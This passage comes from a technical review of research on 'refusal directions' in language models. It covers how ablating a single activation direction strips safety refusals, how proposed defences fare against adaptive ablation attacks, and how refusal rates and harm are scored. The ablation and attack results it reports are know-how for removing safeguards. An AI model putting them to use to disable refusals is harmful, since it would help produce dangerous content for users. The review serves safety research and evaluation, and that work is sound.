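The method gave little protection in a later test. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six published defences on eight models and, for each attack, chose the layer that worked best against the defended model. After ablation, the original Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.801 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, and the version trained with Yu and colleagues' method averaged 0.734. These averages cover nine combinations of training and attack seeds, so a single unusual run probably doesn't explain the weak protection. But Brugere and colleagues used the method's default settings, which Yu and colleagues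 had chosen in trials on their own models.

A related method trains a model to withstand ablation at its most vulnerable layer. It did better in this test, with a harm score of 0.160, but an automated search for a stronger edit raised the score to 0.598. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that in the method's original evaluation, 49% to 68% of attempts also succeeded under variants of ablation. Such training seems to protect a model mainly against edits close to those used in training.

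### Making the direction harder to find

Brugere and colleagues' own defence changes the signal from which researchers estimate the refusal direction. For each layer, they measure how well that direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones:

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

Here m is the average component along the direction and v is the variance of that component. The method trains the model to reduce d while keeping its usual refusals and its usual answers to harmless requests.

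In Qwen2.5 7B, this method lowered the harm score under ablation from 0.801 to 0.052, with almost no change in MMLU. Training without the parts that target d still lowered the score to 0.430. About half of the improvement therefore came from reducing the separation, and half from the additional training on refusals and ordinary answers.

After the full training, the estimated refusal direction distinguished harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance, although another direction still separated them. The model evidently kept both its knowledge of harm and its refusals without the large difference in averages that ablation normally exploits. That difference seems to result from the usual kind of training, and refusal does not seem to require it. However, the attacks mostly used the same prompt collections as the defence, and Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises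 a new direction against the defended model.

A failed ablation also doesn't prove that refusal has spread across many directions. *Fool's Gold* describes another defence that adds a decoy signal to harmful prompts, so that ablation removes the decoy and leaves refusal intact. Refusal might then be as concentrated as before but harder to locate.

A low harm score does not by itself show that a defence has made refusal more robust. One defence in Brugere and colleagues' comparison scored 0.041 under ablation on Qwen2.5 7B, but only 54% of the model's responses were coherent. Another scored 0.003 on Llama-3.2 1B, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

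### Safety during pretraining

Developers can also add safety material to a model's pretraining text. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text rated safe. The other four added unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, either alone or with refusals, tags marking harmful content, or both.

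The version with all of these ingredients lost the fewest refusals after the edit. The version with only filtered and rewritten text refused harmful prompts most often before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterward. So a high refusal rate does not reliably predict how well refusal will survive an edit. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the six versions they tested was trained that way.

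The evidence is weak for two reasons. Each rate comes from only 50 harmful prompts, with a standard error of up to 7 points, and the study gives no error bars. The bigger problem is how the researchers found the direction. They describe subtracting each group's average from its activations and then taking the direction of greatest variation. The subtraction would remove the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is what difference-in-means measures. The direction they removed may therefore have had little to do with refusal in some models, and a small drop in refusals would then be weak evidence of how those models had learned to refuse.

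## Refusals that a single direction does not control

The 2024 experiment tested only refusals of harmful requests. Models also decline when a question has no answer, when they are instructed to, or when a topic is politically sensitive. If one direction controlled all these refusals, the clean 2024 result might only reflect that a model either refuses or doesn't. Later studies have found that several directions can remove refusals of harmful requests, which fits the original account fairly well. They have also found that some refusals of other kinds survive ablation, which is harder to reconcile with that account.

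### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions instead of computing them as differences in means. They trained each direction to remove refusals of harmful requests when ablated, cause refusals of harmless requests when added, and have few side effects. In seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ablating the trained directions worked about as well as ablating difference-in-means directions, with success rates that differed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

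The comparison also replicates the 2024 experiment. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised the rate of successful harmful answers from 0.3–9.1% to 53.1–79.7%. In Gemma-2 9B the rate rose from 0.3% to 79.1%, so the original procedure works on that model.

The drop in TruthfulQA scores was about 40% smaller on average with the trained directions. Removing refusal therefore doesn't seem to require the full drop that Arditi and colleagues saw, and part of that drop may come from something besides refusal in their directions.

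Wollschläger and colleagues then trained sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N so that any mixture of them with non-negative weights would also control refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

These mixtures form a cone. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model family. The weakest directions in a cone removed fewer refusals as the number of dimensions grew, but this decline was smaller in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones.

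Ablating any one of many directions can remove refusal even if the model has only one refusal signal. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a later layer makes the model refuse when the sum of two components is above 8, and a harmful prompt has a component of 6 along each of the two directions. The sum is 12, so the model refuses. Ablating either direction reduces the sum to 6, so the model complies. Ablating the direction halfway between them reduces it to 0, and ablating any other direction in the cone (combinations of the two with non-negative weights) leaves it between 0 and 6. Ablating a combination with a negative weight can fail to remove refusal. For example, ablating (1, −1) leaves the sum at 12.

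In this example, ablation has the least effect along the edges of the cone, and that effect shrinks as the cone gains dimensions. With five equal components, ablating one would remove only a fifth of the sum. Ablating a single direction would also fail if either component could trigger a refusal alone, because the other would remain. The 2024 result is therefore evidence against backup components of this kind, but not against a cone.

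Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a trained direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the activations became less aligned with the difference-in-means direction in later layers, and the reverse was also true. They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

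The researchers found several directions that approximately met this test and still affected refusal, though each did so more weakly. With the first one ablated, the model gave harmful answers about 36% of the time, and ablating later ones produced them less often. In Gemma-2 2B, the researchers had to ablate four of them together to beat the single difference-in-means direction. Results also varied so much between training runs that they trained five candidates for each independent direction and kept the best.

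This is reasonable evidence that refusal has more than one part. But the researchers trained every direction towards answers the model wrote with its difference-in-means direction ablated, so the search may have favoured directions with similar effects. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar structure in Llama 3 8B, with one dominant refusal direction and smaller ones for features such as role-playing that strengthen or weaken it. Neither study undermines the practical finding that ablating one well-chosen direction removes most refusals of harmful requests.

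### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusals that have different causes. Its eleven sets of prompts include requests for hate speech, professional advice and help with crimes. Other prompts treat the model as human, leave out necessary information, have no determinable answer or need an ability the model lacks. One set contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

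The researchers estimated a direction for each set in Gemma-2 9B. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, since repeated estimates for the same kind of request had average similarities above 0.95. Most sets shared one pool of harmless prompts, which would tend to make their directions more alike.

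At high strength, adding almost any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused at least 92% of 100 harmful prompts and at least 92% of 100 harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. The stated reason for refusing depended on the direction. Adding the direction from requests that treat the model as human produced refusals on the grounds that Gemma was only an AI, while adding the crime direction produced refusals on safety or ethical grounds.

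Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect. A strong enough push along any of these directions makes the model refuse almost everything, and their effects can't differ much once all the refusal rates are near 100%. At a moderate strength, the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. Even at high strength, the effects sometimes differed. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%.

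Ablation separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. The researchers ablated one direction derived from safety prompts and tested each model on 47 requests of each kind, all of which the unedited Gemma had refused. The table shows the share still refused after ablation.

| Kind of request | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
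| General safety concerns | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Treats the model as human | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No determinable answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

In Gemma, ablating the safety direction removed nearly all refusals of crime and hate-speech requests but left 34% to 45% of the four non-safety kinds of refusal. It still removed more than half of those, so the different kinds of refusal have a good deal in common. The drops in Llama and Qwen are less certain because the table doesn't give their own refusal rates before ablation.

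Some non-safety refusals probably remain because the request is impossible to fulfil, and these may not need a second direction to explain them. A model with no tendency to refuse still can't transcribe a recording that isn't attached, and asking for the file may be the only sensible reply. The scorer sometimes labels such replies as refusals.

The same study found that small changes in how a direction is estimated can greatly change how many refusals it removes. It reports that a direction from mixed prompts removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, but these figures match the best of several estimation methods in its appendix. A plain mixture of all eleven kinds of refusal removed only 35% to 46% on average over five random samples of prompts. In Qwen 7B, the individual samples ranged from 17% to 64%. Difference-in-means can evidently give inconsistent results when the prompts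 come from many kinds of refusal.

### Refusing because of an instruction

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two causes of refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B. In one condition, the model refused a harmful request because of its safety training. In the other, it refused because it was prompted to refuse every request, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion.

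They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions needed to control a behaviour reliably. They score each edit by its steerability, S, which is the share of responses that are coherent and change in the intended way. For addition, the model must refuse, and for ablation, it must not. A behaviour has dimensionality t if both kinds of edit meet two conditions as the number of directions, k, increases:

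S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Steerability should therefore improve, or at least not fall, until there are t directions, and then level off. The formulas don't define how high S must be to count as reliable control, so if the curve levels off at a low score, researchers still have to judge separately whether that score is high enough.

To remove several directions at once, Wang and colleagues subtract everything in the space they span:

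x′ = x − Px

Here P projects an activation onto that space. With one direction, this is ordinary directional ablation.

For each kind of refusal, they used 200 contrasting pairs to find 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions by three standard methods. Each safety pair had a harmful prompt and a harmless one. Each general-refusal pair had one harmless question with two answers that the model wrote under instruction, a refusal and a helpful reply.

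They tested addition on 50 harmless questions. For ablation, they used 50 examples in each of four conditions:

- harmful requests alone
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

Each example had three sampled replies. A rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points if those replies were independent, and about 7 points if the three replies to each example always agreed. The experiment can therefore detect a near-total loss of refusals, but not small gains from adding a direction.

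| | Refusal from safety training | Refusal in general contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding directions | One direction was nearly enough | In Llama, gains mostly levelled off after three |
| Ablating directions in Llama | One direction removed refusals | Up to five failed in all four conditions |
| Ablating directions in Qwen | One direction removed refusals | Refusals changed, but many replies became incoherent |
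| Conclusion | Dimensionality of 1 | Five directions did not give reliable control |

Ablating a single safety direction still removed refusals of harmful requests when the prompt repeated that the model should refuse them. The same ablation had little effect on refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse everything.

Several methods found usable safety directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues had also found several by training. Principal component analysis did not find a usable direction in Llama. It can discard the difference in averages, as can the method in Agnihotri and colleagues' study of safety pretraining.

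### Other explanations for the gap

Wang and colleagues estimated the safety directions from activations at the ends of prompts, before the model answered, and the general directions from activations at the ends of finished answers. Activations at the end of an answer may reflect a refusal the model has already written more than a decision to refuse.

A test in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that the prompts used to derive a direction could greatly affect how many refusals its ablation removes. One direction came from prompts that forced the model to give either a fixed refusal or a fixed word of agreement, and another came from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma-2 9B, ablating the first removed 18.9% of ordinary refusals, while ablating the second removed 75.8%. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, the figures were 45.3% and 84.0%.

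Poor estimation could therefore explain why five general directions failed, but not why the safety direction, which worked well on harmful requests, did little against the instruction to refuse everything. Instructed refusal seems to depend on something else. A better method might still find one direction that controls it, because Wang and colleagues tested only particular sets of directions.

The instruction also stays in the prompt, so the model can keep attending to it throughout the reply. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction in all layers, but Wang and colleagues did so only in the middle third, so later layers may have restored the signal. The same limited edit was enough to suppress safety refusals, even with a safety instruction in the prompt. But that instruction applied only to harmful requests and may have pushed the model towards refusal less strongly than an order to refuse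 everything.

The most natural explanation may be that instructed refusal is just one case of following instructions, like answering in French or in one sentence when told to, so training need not have given it a separate direction. Removing the ability to follow instructions might damage much else, which would fit the incoherent replies from Qwen. This explanation would also fit the 2024 tests on Llama-2, where a default system prompt full of safety instructions brought back many refusals after ablation.

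Wang and colleagues scored safety refusal and instructed refusal, both yes-or-no outcomes, with the same judge in the same models. One direction controlled safety refusal, but neither that direction nor up to five others reliably controlled instructed refusal. So a yes-or-no outcome isn't enough to make an intervention work reliably, though it may still help. The study tested only two small models and one wording of the instruction, so it can't establish how often such interventions fail. The large 2024 effect seems to depend at least partly on how safety training produces refusal, for example through the repeated openings discussed earlier.

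For a fairer comparison, the researchers could estimate both directions at the same token, just before the reply. For instructed refusal, they could give the model the same harmless questions twice, once with an instruction to refuse and once with an instruction to answer. They could then ablate each direction at every layer and match the two kinds of refusal on how likely the unedited model was to refuse.

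### Politically sensitive topics

Some Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics as well as harmful requests. Both kinds of refusal come from training rather than from an instruction in the prompt, so they offer a closer comparison.

*Refusal Steering* builds on *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), which describes a direction for controlling censorship in instruction-tuned models. In the newer study, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove political refusals while leaving safety refusals in place. They adjusted difference-in-means to give less weight to directions along which ordinary, compliant prompts already vary widely:

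v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m_refused − m_answered)

Each m is an average activation, Σ describes how the activations of answered prompts vary, and λ keeps the calculation stable. They subtracted a small amount of the resulting direction at several layers, which is a gentler edit than full ablation. The table gives refusal rates on 340 political prompts and 100 harmful ones.

| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
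|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next 4B Thinking | 81.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Next 4B Instruct | 89.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 55% |

In the largest model, the edit removed most political refusals without reducing safety refusals, but in the smaller models it reduced both. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different refusals more similarly. The evidence includes only one large model, and the result reported for it is the best of eight combinations of method and training data. With the other seven, the model refused between 81% and 92% of harmful requests, so the way a direction is estimated affects how well it separates political refusals from safety refusals.

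They also report that the refusal signal is spread over many dimensions, meaning that the direction has sizeable values in many coordinates. This is compatible with a single direction, since (0.6, 0.8), for example, has values in two coordinates but is one direction.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that the angle between the political and safety directions differs between developers' models. In four of five models, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.1. In the fifth, GLM-4 9B, the similarity reached 0.93 in an early layer but was 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political prompts. Small samples can be very misleading. For one model, 8 pairs of safety prompts gave a similarity of 0.83, while 120 pairs gave 0.06.

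In Qwen3 8B, removing a direction based on questions about Tiananmen ended outright refusals of those questions, while removing the safety direction left 35% of responses as refusals. But removing a direction based on eight political topics lowered the refusal rate on a broader set of prompts only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Political refusal in this model seems less concentrated in a single direction than safety refusal, where removing one direction often suppresses refusals across fraud, malware and harassment.

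Only 1% of the new answers were accurate after the political edit, and about 72% were confabulated. For instance, the model replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank concludes that the direction also carries factual knowledge. The strength of the edit may be partly responsible, because Frank subtracted the component along the direction between 2 and 20 times, whereas ordinary ablation subtracts it once. Subtracting it eight times turns a component of 1 into −7. However, similar edits along the safety direction produced no wrong events, so excessive strength probably isn't the whole explanation.

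Across three other models, the political edit raised the number of accurate answers only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%). Many of those responses weren't refusals before the edit. On 16 political prompts in Chinese, Qwen2.5 7B refused 6.2%, Qwen3 8B refused 25% and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. But a judge gave both Qwen3.5 models 5 out of 5 for repeating the Chinese government's position, compared with 4.33 for Qwen2.5. Removing refusal would change little in these newer models, because they already answer the prompts, but with the government's position.

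## What a yes-or-no score adds to the effect and what it hides

A refusal rate of zero can leave out most of what matters about a response, as the Qwen3.5 models' political answers show. A yes-or-no score also changes how large and how precise an effect looks, and it accounts for some of the 2024 result's apparent low variance.

### A threshold model of refusal

Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal quantity z is above a cut-off, and that z is normally distributed over harmful prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If the average prompt lies d standard deviations above the cut-off, the refusal rate is

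p = Φ(d)

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d. With d = 2, the model refuses 97.7% of the prompts. An edit that lowers z by four standard deviations on every prompt gives d = −2, and the refusal rate falls to 2.3%.

The effect of a smaller edit depends heavily on the model's starting refusal rate. Lowering z by half a standard deviation reduces a 50% refusal rate to 31%, but a 97.7% rate only to 93%.

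The table compares the yes-or-no score with a direct measurement of z. It gives each effect as a multiple of its standard error, for an assumed 100 prompts before the edit and 100 different ones after it.

| Refusal rate before | Shift in z (standard deviations) | Refusal rate after | Effect ÷ standard error, yes-or-no score | Effect ÷ standard error, z measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
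| 50.0% | 0.5 | 30.9% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 50.0% | 9.1 | 14 |
| 97.7% | 4 | 2.3% | 45 | 28 |

The yes-or-no score makes small shifts harder to detect, especially in a model that starts near 100% refusal. For a shift of four standard deviations, it makes the effect look more certain than a direct measurement would, because rates near 0% and 100% have small standard errors. But it can't make a small shift look large, because a shift of half a standard deviation moves the refusal rate by at most 20 points, wherever the model starts.

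Converting refusal rates back into shifts can change how two effects compare. In Young's November 2026 study, an edit based on plain difference-in-means lowered refusals by 22.9 points in the 2024 Mistral Small (from 55.7% to 32.8%) and by 15.6 points in Qwen3.8 27B (from 89.9% to 74.3%). In percentage points, the first effect is about 1.5 times the second, but the implied shifts are nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.62 standard deviations.

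For Llama-3 8B in the 2024 experiment, the fall in refusal rate from 95% to 1% implies a shift of 4.0 standard deviations. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on the one refusal left among 100 responses. The shift would be 3.5 with three refusals left and infinite with none.

The model also assumes that the edit lowers z equally on every prompt. Ablation sets a component to zero, so it may also remove some of the variation between prompts. If the standard deviation of z fell from 1 to 0.5, a refusal rate of 2.3% would put the average only one unit below the cut-off, a shift of three units instead of four. The two refusal rates alone can't distinguish these cases.

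### Information lost at the cut-off

For detecting a small shift, the share of the information in z that a yes-or-no score keeps is

φ(d)² / (p(1 − p))

where φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d. This is 64% when the model refuses half the prompts and 13% when it refuses 97.7% of them. To match 100 direct measurements of z, a researcher would need about 160 yes-or-no results in the first case and more than 750 in the second.

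A yes-or-no score can also hide differences between edited models. After ablation, the odds that a response to an average prompt would open with a refusal were about 27,000 times higher in Qwen 72B than in Gemma 2B, based on the log-odds that Arditi and colleagues measured. If every prompt had its model's average log-odds, a test of 100 prompts would probably find one or two refusals in Qwen and none in Gemma, a difference well within sampling noise.

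Some researchers use a cut-off to convert a graded score into a yes-or-no score. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.4 on their compliance scale, so a rise from 0.39 to 0.41 changes whether a prompt counts as refused, but a further rise to 1 does not.

They were stricter when choosing prompts to estimate the refusal direction. They classed a prompt as a refusal if at least 80% of its answers scored below 0.2, classed it as compliance if at least 80% scored above 0.8, and discarded the rest. This gives a cleaner estimate of the direction, but makes the two groups more distinct than in an ordinary sample of prompts.

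### What the scorers count

Phrase matching searches a response for stock refusals. It detects memorised refusals well, but as Arditi and colleagues note, it doesn't measure whether a response is coherent or harmful. A judge, usually a language model, classifies the response as a refusal or not. A harmful-content classifier is also usually a language model, but it checks whether the response contains harmful material or carries out the request.

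These scorers can easily disagree. The table gives the labels one would expect for five invented responses to a harmful request.

| Response | Phrase matching | Judge of refusal | Harmful-content classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock apology | Refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| Full instructions with a warning that they are illegal | Refusal if "illegal" is on the list | Not a refusal | Harmful |
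| An offer to discuss something else, with no stock phrase | Not a refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| Vague remarks about the topic | Not a refusal | Could be either | Not harmful |
| Incoherent text | Not a refusal | Could be either | Not harmful |

The score also depends on which part of the response the scorer checks. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes answers that first offer help with creative writing and then decline to write fake reviews. A search limited to opening phrases would miss these refusals. The opening can be especially misleading after ablation. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports an edit to Gemma-2 9B that removes the refusal at the start of the answer, while the rest still deflects.

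### Phrase matching against a judge

Young scored the same responses with a list of 33 words and phrases and with Ai2's judge, WildGuard. Eight of the 32 edits to the larger models did not use a refusal direction.

| Models | Refused, by phrases | Refused, by WildGuard | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 unedited models | 82.8% | 80.2% | 92% | 70% | 0.73 |
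| 32 edited versions of the larger models | 42.0% | 32.3% | 72% | 53% | 0.40 |
| 8 edited models from the public | 22.9% | 6.4% | 79% | 74% | 0.18 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two scorers agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each scorer assigned its labels at random, at its usual rate. For the 32 edited models, both would assign "refusal" 0.420 × 0.323 = 13.6% of the time and "not a refusal" 0.580 × 0.677 = 39.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52.8%. The observed agreement was 71.8%, so kappa is 0.190 / 0.472, or 0.40.

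Kappa can be low just because nearly all the labels are the same. This happened with the public models, where raw agreement was higher than for the 32 edited models but kappa was much lower. It can't explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.40, because the labels were more evenly split after the edits and raw agreement fell too.

Most of the disagreement came from responses that only the phrase list counted as refusals. Young's 42 main edited models, including ten smaller ones, produced 7,503 of these and 4,059 that only WildGuard counted. In a rough text search, 91% of the 7,503 matched only warning words such as "illegal" or "harmful" and contained no first-person refusal. Many were probably long answers that complied and added a disclaimer.

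Limiting the phrase search to the first 100 tokens nearly removed the average gap, with refusal rates of 32.0% by phrase list and 31.5% by WildGuard. On individual models, the two methods still differed by 7.0 points on average, with the phrase list higher for some models and lower for others. A phrase list can therefore be accurate on average and still rank two edited models in the wrong order.

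WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, a judge from Alibaba, agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on the unedited models and 0.82 after the edits. This doesn't prove that either is right, since they could be making the same mistakes.

### Judges checked against people

Young had no human labels for the edited models' responses and notes that WildGuard has not been validated on such responses. The study cites Xie and colleagues, who measured agreement with human labels and found a kappa of 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judges fine-tuned for the task.

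*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports much higher figures, 0.80 for phrase matching and 0.93 for WildGuard, on 401 responses. That test included only responses on which the human annotators agreed, so it left out the hardest cases. The judge did better than phrase matching in both comparisons, but the accuracy of each clearly depends on which responses are tested.

A judge's errors can also hide some of the effect of ablation. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), five safety classifiers correctly identified 98.9% of refusals on average but only 86.1% of compliant answers. If those error rates stayed the same after an edit,

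measured fall = (0.989 + 0.861 − 1) × true fall = 0.85 × true fall

A true fall from 95% to 1% would appear as a fall from 94.6% to 14.7%. The measured effect would shrink from 94 points to a still very large 80.

The error rates may change after an edit, however, because edited models write differently. Young cites a hand check by Rocchetti and Ferrara in which a judge overcounted refusals among answers with disclaimers. Such answers are probably more common after an edit, which would make the edit look weaker than it is.

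### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A model that stops refusing may still give a harmless answer. Among the 32 edited models' responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% harmful. WildGuard's separate label for harmful responses applied to only 55.8% of them. Using the HarmBench classifier to judge harm, 16.8% of all the edited models' responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

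Classifier error may explain part of this gap. Xie and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.53 between the HarmBench classifier and human labels. Unfinished answers probably explain little of it. Young stopped generation at 512 tokens, and about two-thirds of the non-refusals from the 42 edited models reached that limit, but giving the classifier only the first 256 tokens lowered the share of harmful responses by just 1.6 points.

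Other responses may be hedged or incomplete. Young cites Weidener and colleagues, who found that yes-or-no refusal scores miss this kind of partial compliance.

An answer can also comply fully and still be useless. Young reports that David and Gervais found that removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but the size of the model limited how well it succeeded.

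Damage from the edit is probably not the main reason for such failures. Across Young's 42 edited models, the average score on five capability tests changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. A model that couldn't do a task before ablation usually still can't do it afterwards. Helping with a harmful task therefore requires ability as well as willingness, and a refusal rate measures only willingness.

### How much of the effect survives

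Averaged over Young's 32 edits to the larger models, refusals fell by 47.8 points, while harmful answers rose by 35.0 points according to the HarmBench classifier and by 31.8 points according to WildGuard. Measured by harmful answers, the stricter outcome, the effect is therefore about 73% as large with HarmBench and 66% as large with WildGuard, so some of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

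The share varies widely between edits. The table shows four, all based on a refusal direction. The "refined" version adjusts the difference-in-means edit to reduce side effects.

| Model and edit | Fall in refusals (points) | Rise in harmful answers, HarmBench classifier (points) | Rise in harmful answers, WildGuard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, refined | 72.9 | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| OLMo-2 32B, refined | 79.6 | 68.5 | 65.4 |
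| Gemma-4 31B, refined | 48.9 | 24.7 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-2 32B, plain difference-in-means | 49.7 | 17.0 | 14.2 |

After ablation with plain difference-in-means, OLMo-2 32B refused a third of the prompts, gave harmful answers to about a third, and did neither for the rest. Counting every non-refusal as a success would make the edit look about twice as effective at producing harmful answers as it was.

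The rise in harmful answers came much closer to matching the fall in refusals when an edit removed nearly all refusals. Eight of Young's 42 edited models refused fewer than 5% of the prompts. Measured with the HarmBench classifier, the rise in harmful answers in these eight was 83% to 90% of the fall in refusals. Measured with WildGuard, it was 71% to 94%. Four of the eight edits did not use a refusal direction.

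The 2024 result for Llama-3 8B fits this pattern. The model's refusal score fell by 94 points and its safety score fell by 82, or 87% as much. In the threshold model, the implied shift is 4.0 standard deviations for refusals and 2.9 for safety, which is still very large.

The HarmBench results from the same experiment are consistent with this. Without a system prompt, every edited model gave harmful answers to at least 61.0% of the requests. The unedited models did so for at most 9.5%, but the researchers tested them with the default system prompts, which probably lowered the rate for Llama-2. Even if the rate without those prompts were somewhat higher, ablation would have raised harmful compliance by around 50 percentage points or more in every model.

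## Single-direction interventions on graded behaviours

Refusal is fairly easy to score because a model usually either answers or declines. Many other behaviours that matter for alignment are graded. A model can flatter a user a little or a lot, and it can mislead by leaving out one detail or by lying outright. Researchers have tried single-direction edits on dozens of these behaviours. The average effects are often large, but they tend to be less uniform than the 2024 effect on refusal, and the edits more often have side effects.

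### Multiple-choice tests

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early broad test of steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. Most of the datasets cover a single attitude or personality trait. Each question has two possible answers, one of which matches the behaviour. For example, a question about short-sightedness might offer $10 now or $100 in a week.

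The researchers appended each answer in turn and estimated a direction by difference-in-means at the answer token. They then added multiples of this direction at one layer and measured the log-odds of the matching answer against the other.

The effects varied widely, both between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In many of the datasets that were hardest to steer, adding the direction made the matching answer less likely for almost half the questions.

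The answer format explains some of this. In some datasets, steering worked better when the matching answer was labelled A rather than B, or Yes rather than No. The researchers had balanced the labels when they estimated the direction, but balancing doesn't make a model equally responsive to both labels.

The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so how well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Most directions still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's instructions, though usually less well.

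This edit changed one token at one layer, so it was much smaller than the one Arditi and colleagues used on refusal, which changed every token at every layer. Some of the weak results may therefore be due to the edit rather than the behaviours.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better prompts would make steering more reliable. It estimated directions in Llama-2 7B on 36 datasets, using seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction about the behaviour, or five examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. Steering still moved answers the wrong way on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

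Directions from different prompt types had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the same datasets were hard to steer, and the same ones easy, whichever direction was used. Better prompts therefore seem unlikely to make the hard datasets easier to steer.

In Braun's longer follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering raised the log-odds of the matching answer by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 in the six most steerable datasets, depending on the prompt type. This multiplies the odds by about 8 to 23. Steering still lowered the log-odds for 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions in these datasets. In the six least steerable datasets, it lowered them for about half of the questions, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

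With enough questions, a study can measure the average shift precisely even when the shift varies widely between questions. If the shifts are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, the average shift is about 0.43 standard deviations. With 500 questions, its standard error is 0.045 standard deviations, so the average is nearly ten standard errors above zero. A second team using new questions would probably get a similar average, even though the edit would be unreliable on any one question.

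### Two measures that predict reliability

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the activations that predict how well steering works. The steering direction is the average difference in activations between paired matching and non-matching answers. One of the two properties, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and that direction. The table shows two invented behaviours with two pairs each.

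| Behaviour | Individual differences | Average | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) and (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0.97 |
| B | (1, 4) and (1, −4) | (1, 0) | 0.24 |

All four differences have the same length. In B they mostly cancel, which leaves a short average that resembles neither pair.

The other property is how well the matching and non-matching activations separate along the steering direction:

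d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂) / 2)

m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. Suppose the matching answers lie at 9 and 11 and the others at 4 and 6. The averages are 10 and 5 and both variances are 1, so d′ is 5. If the matching answers lie at 5 and 15 and the others at 0 and 10, the averages are still 10 and 5, but both variances are 25, so d′ is 1. The groups now overlap, and no single shift suits every example.

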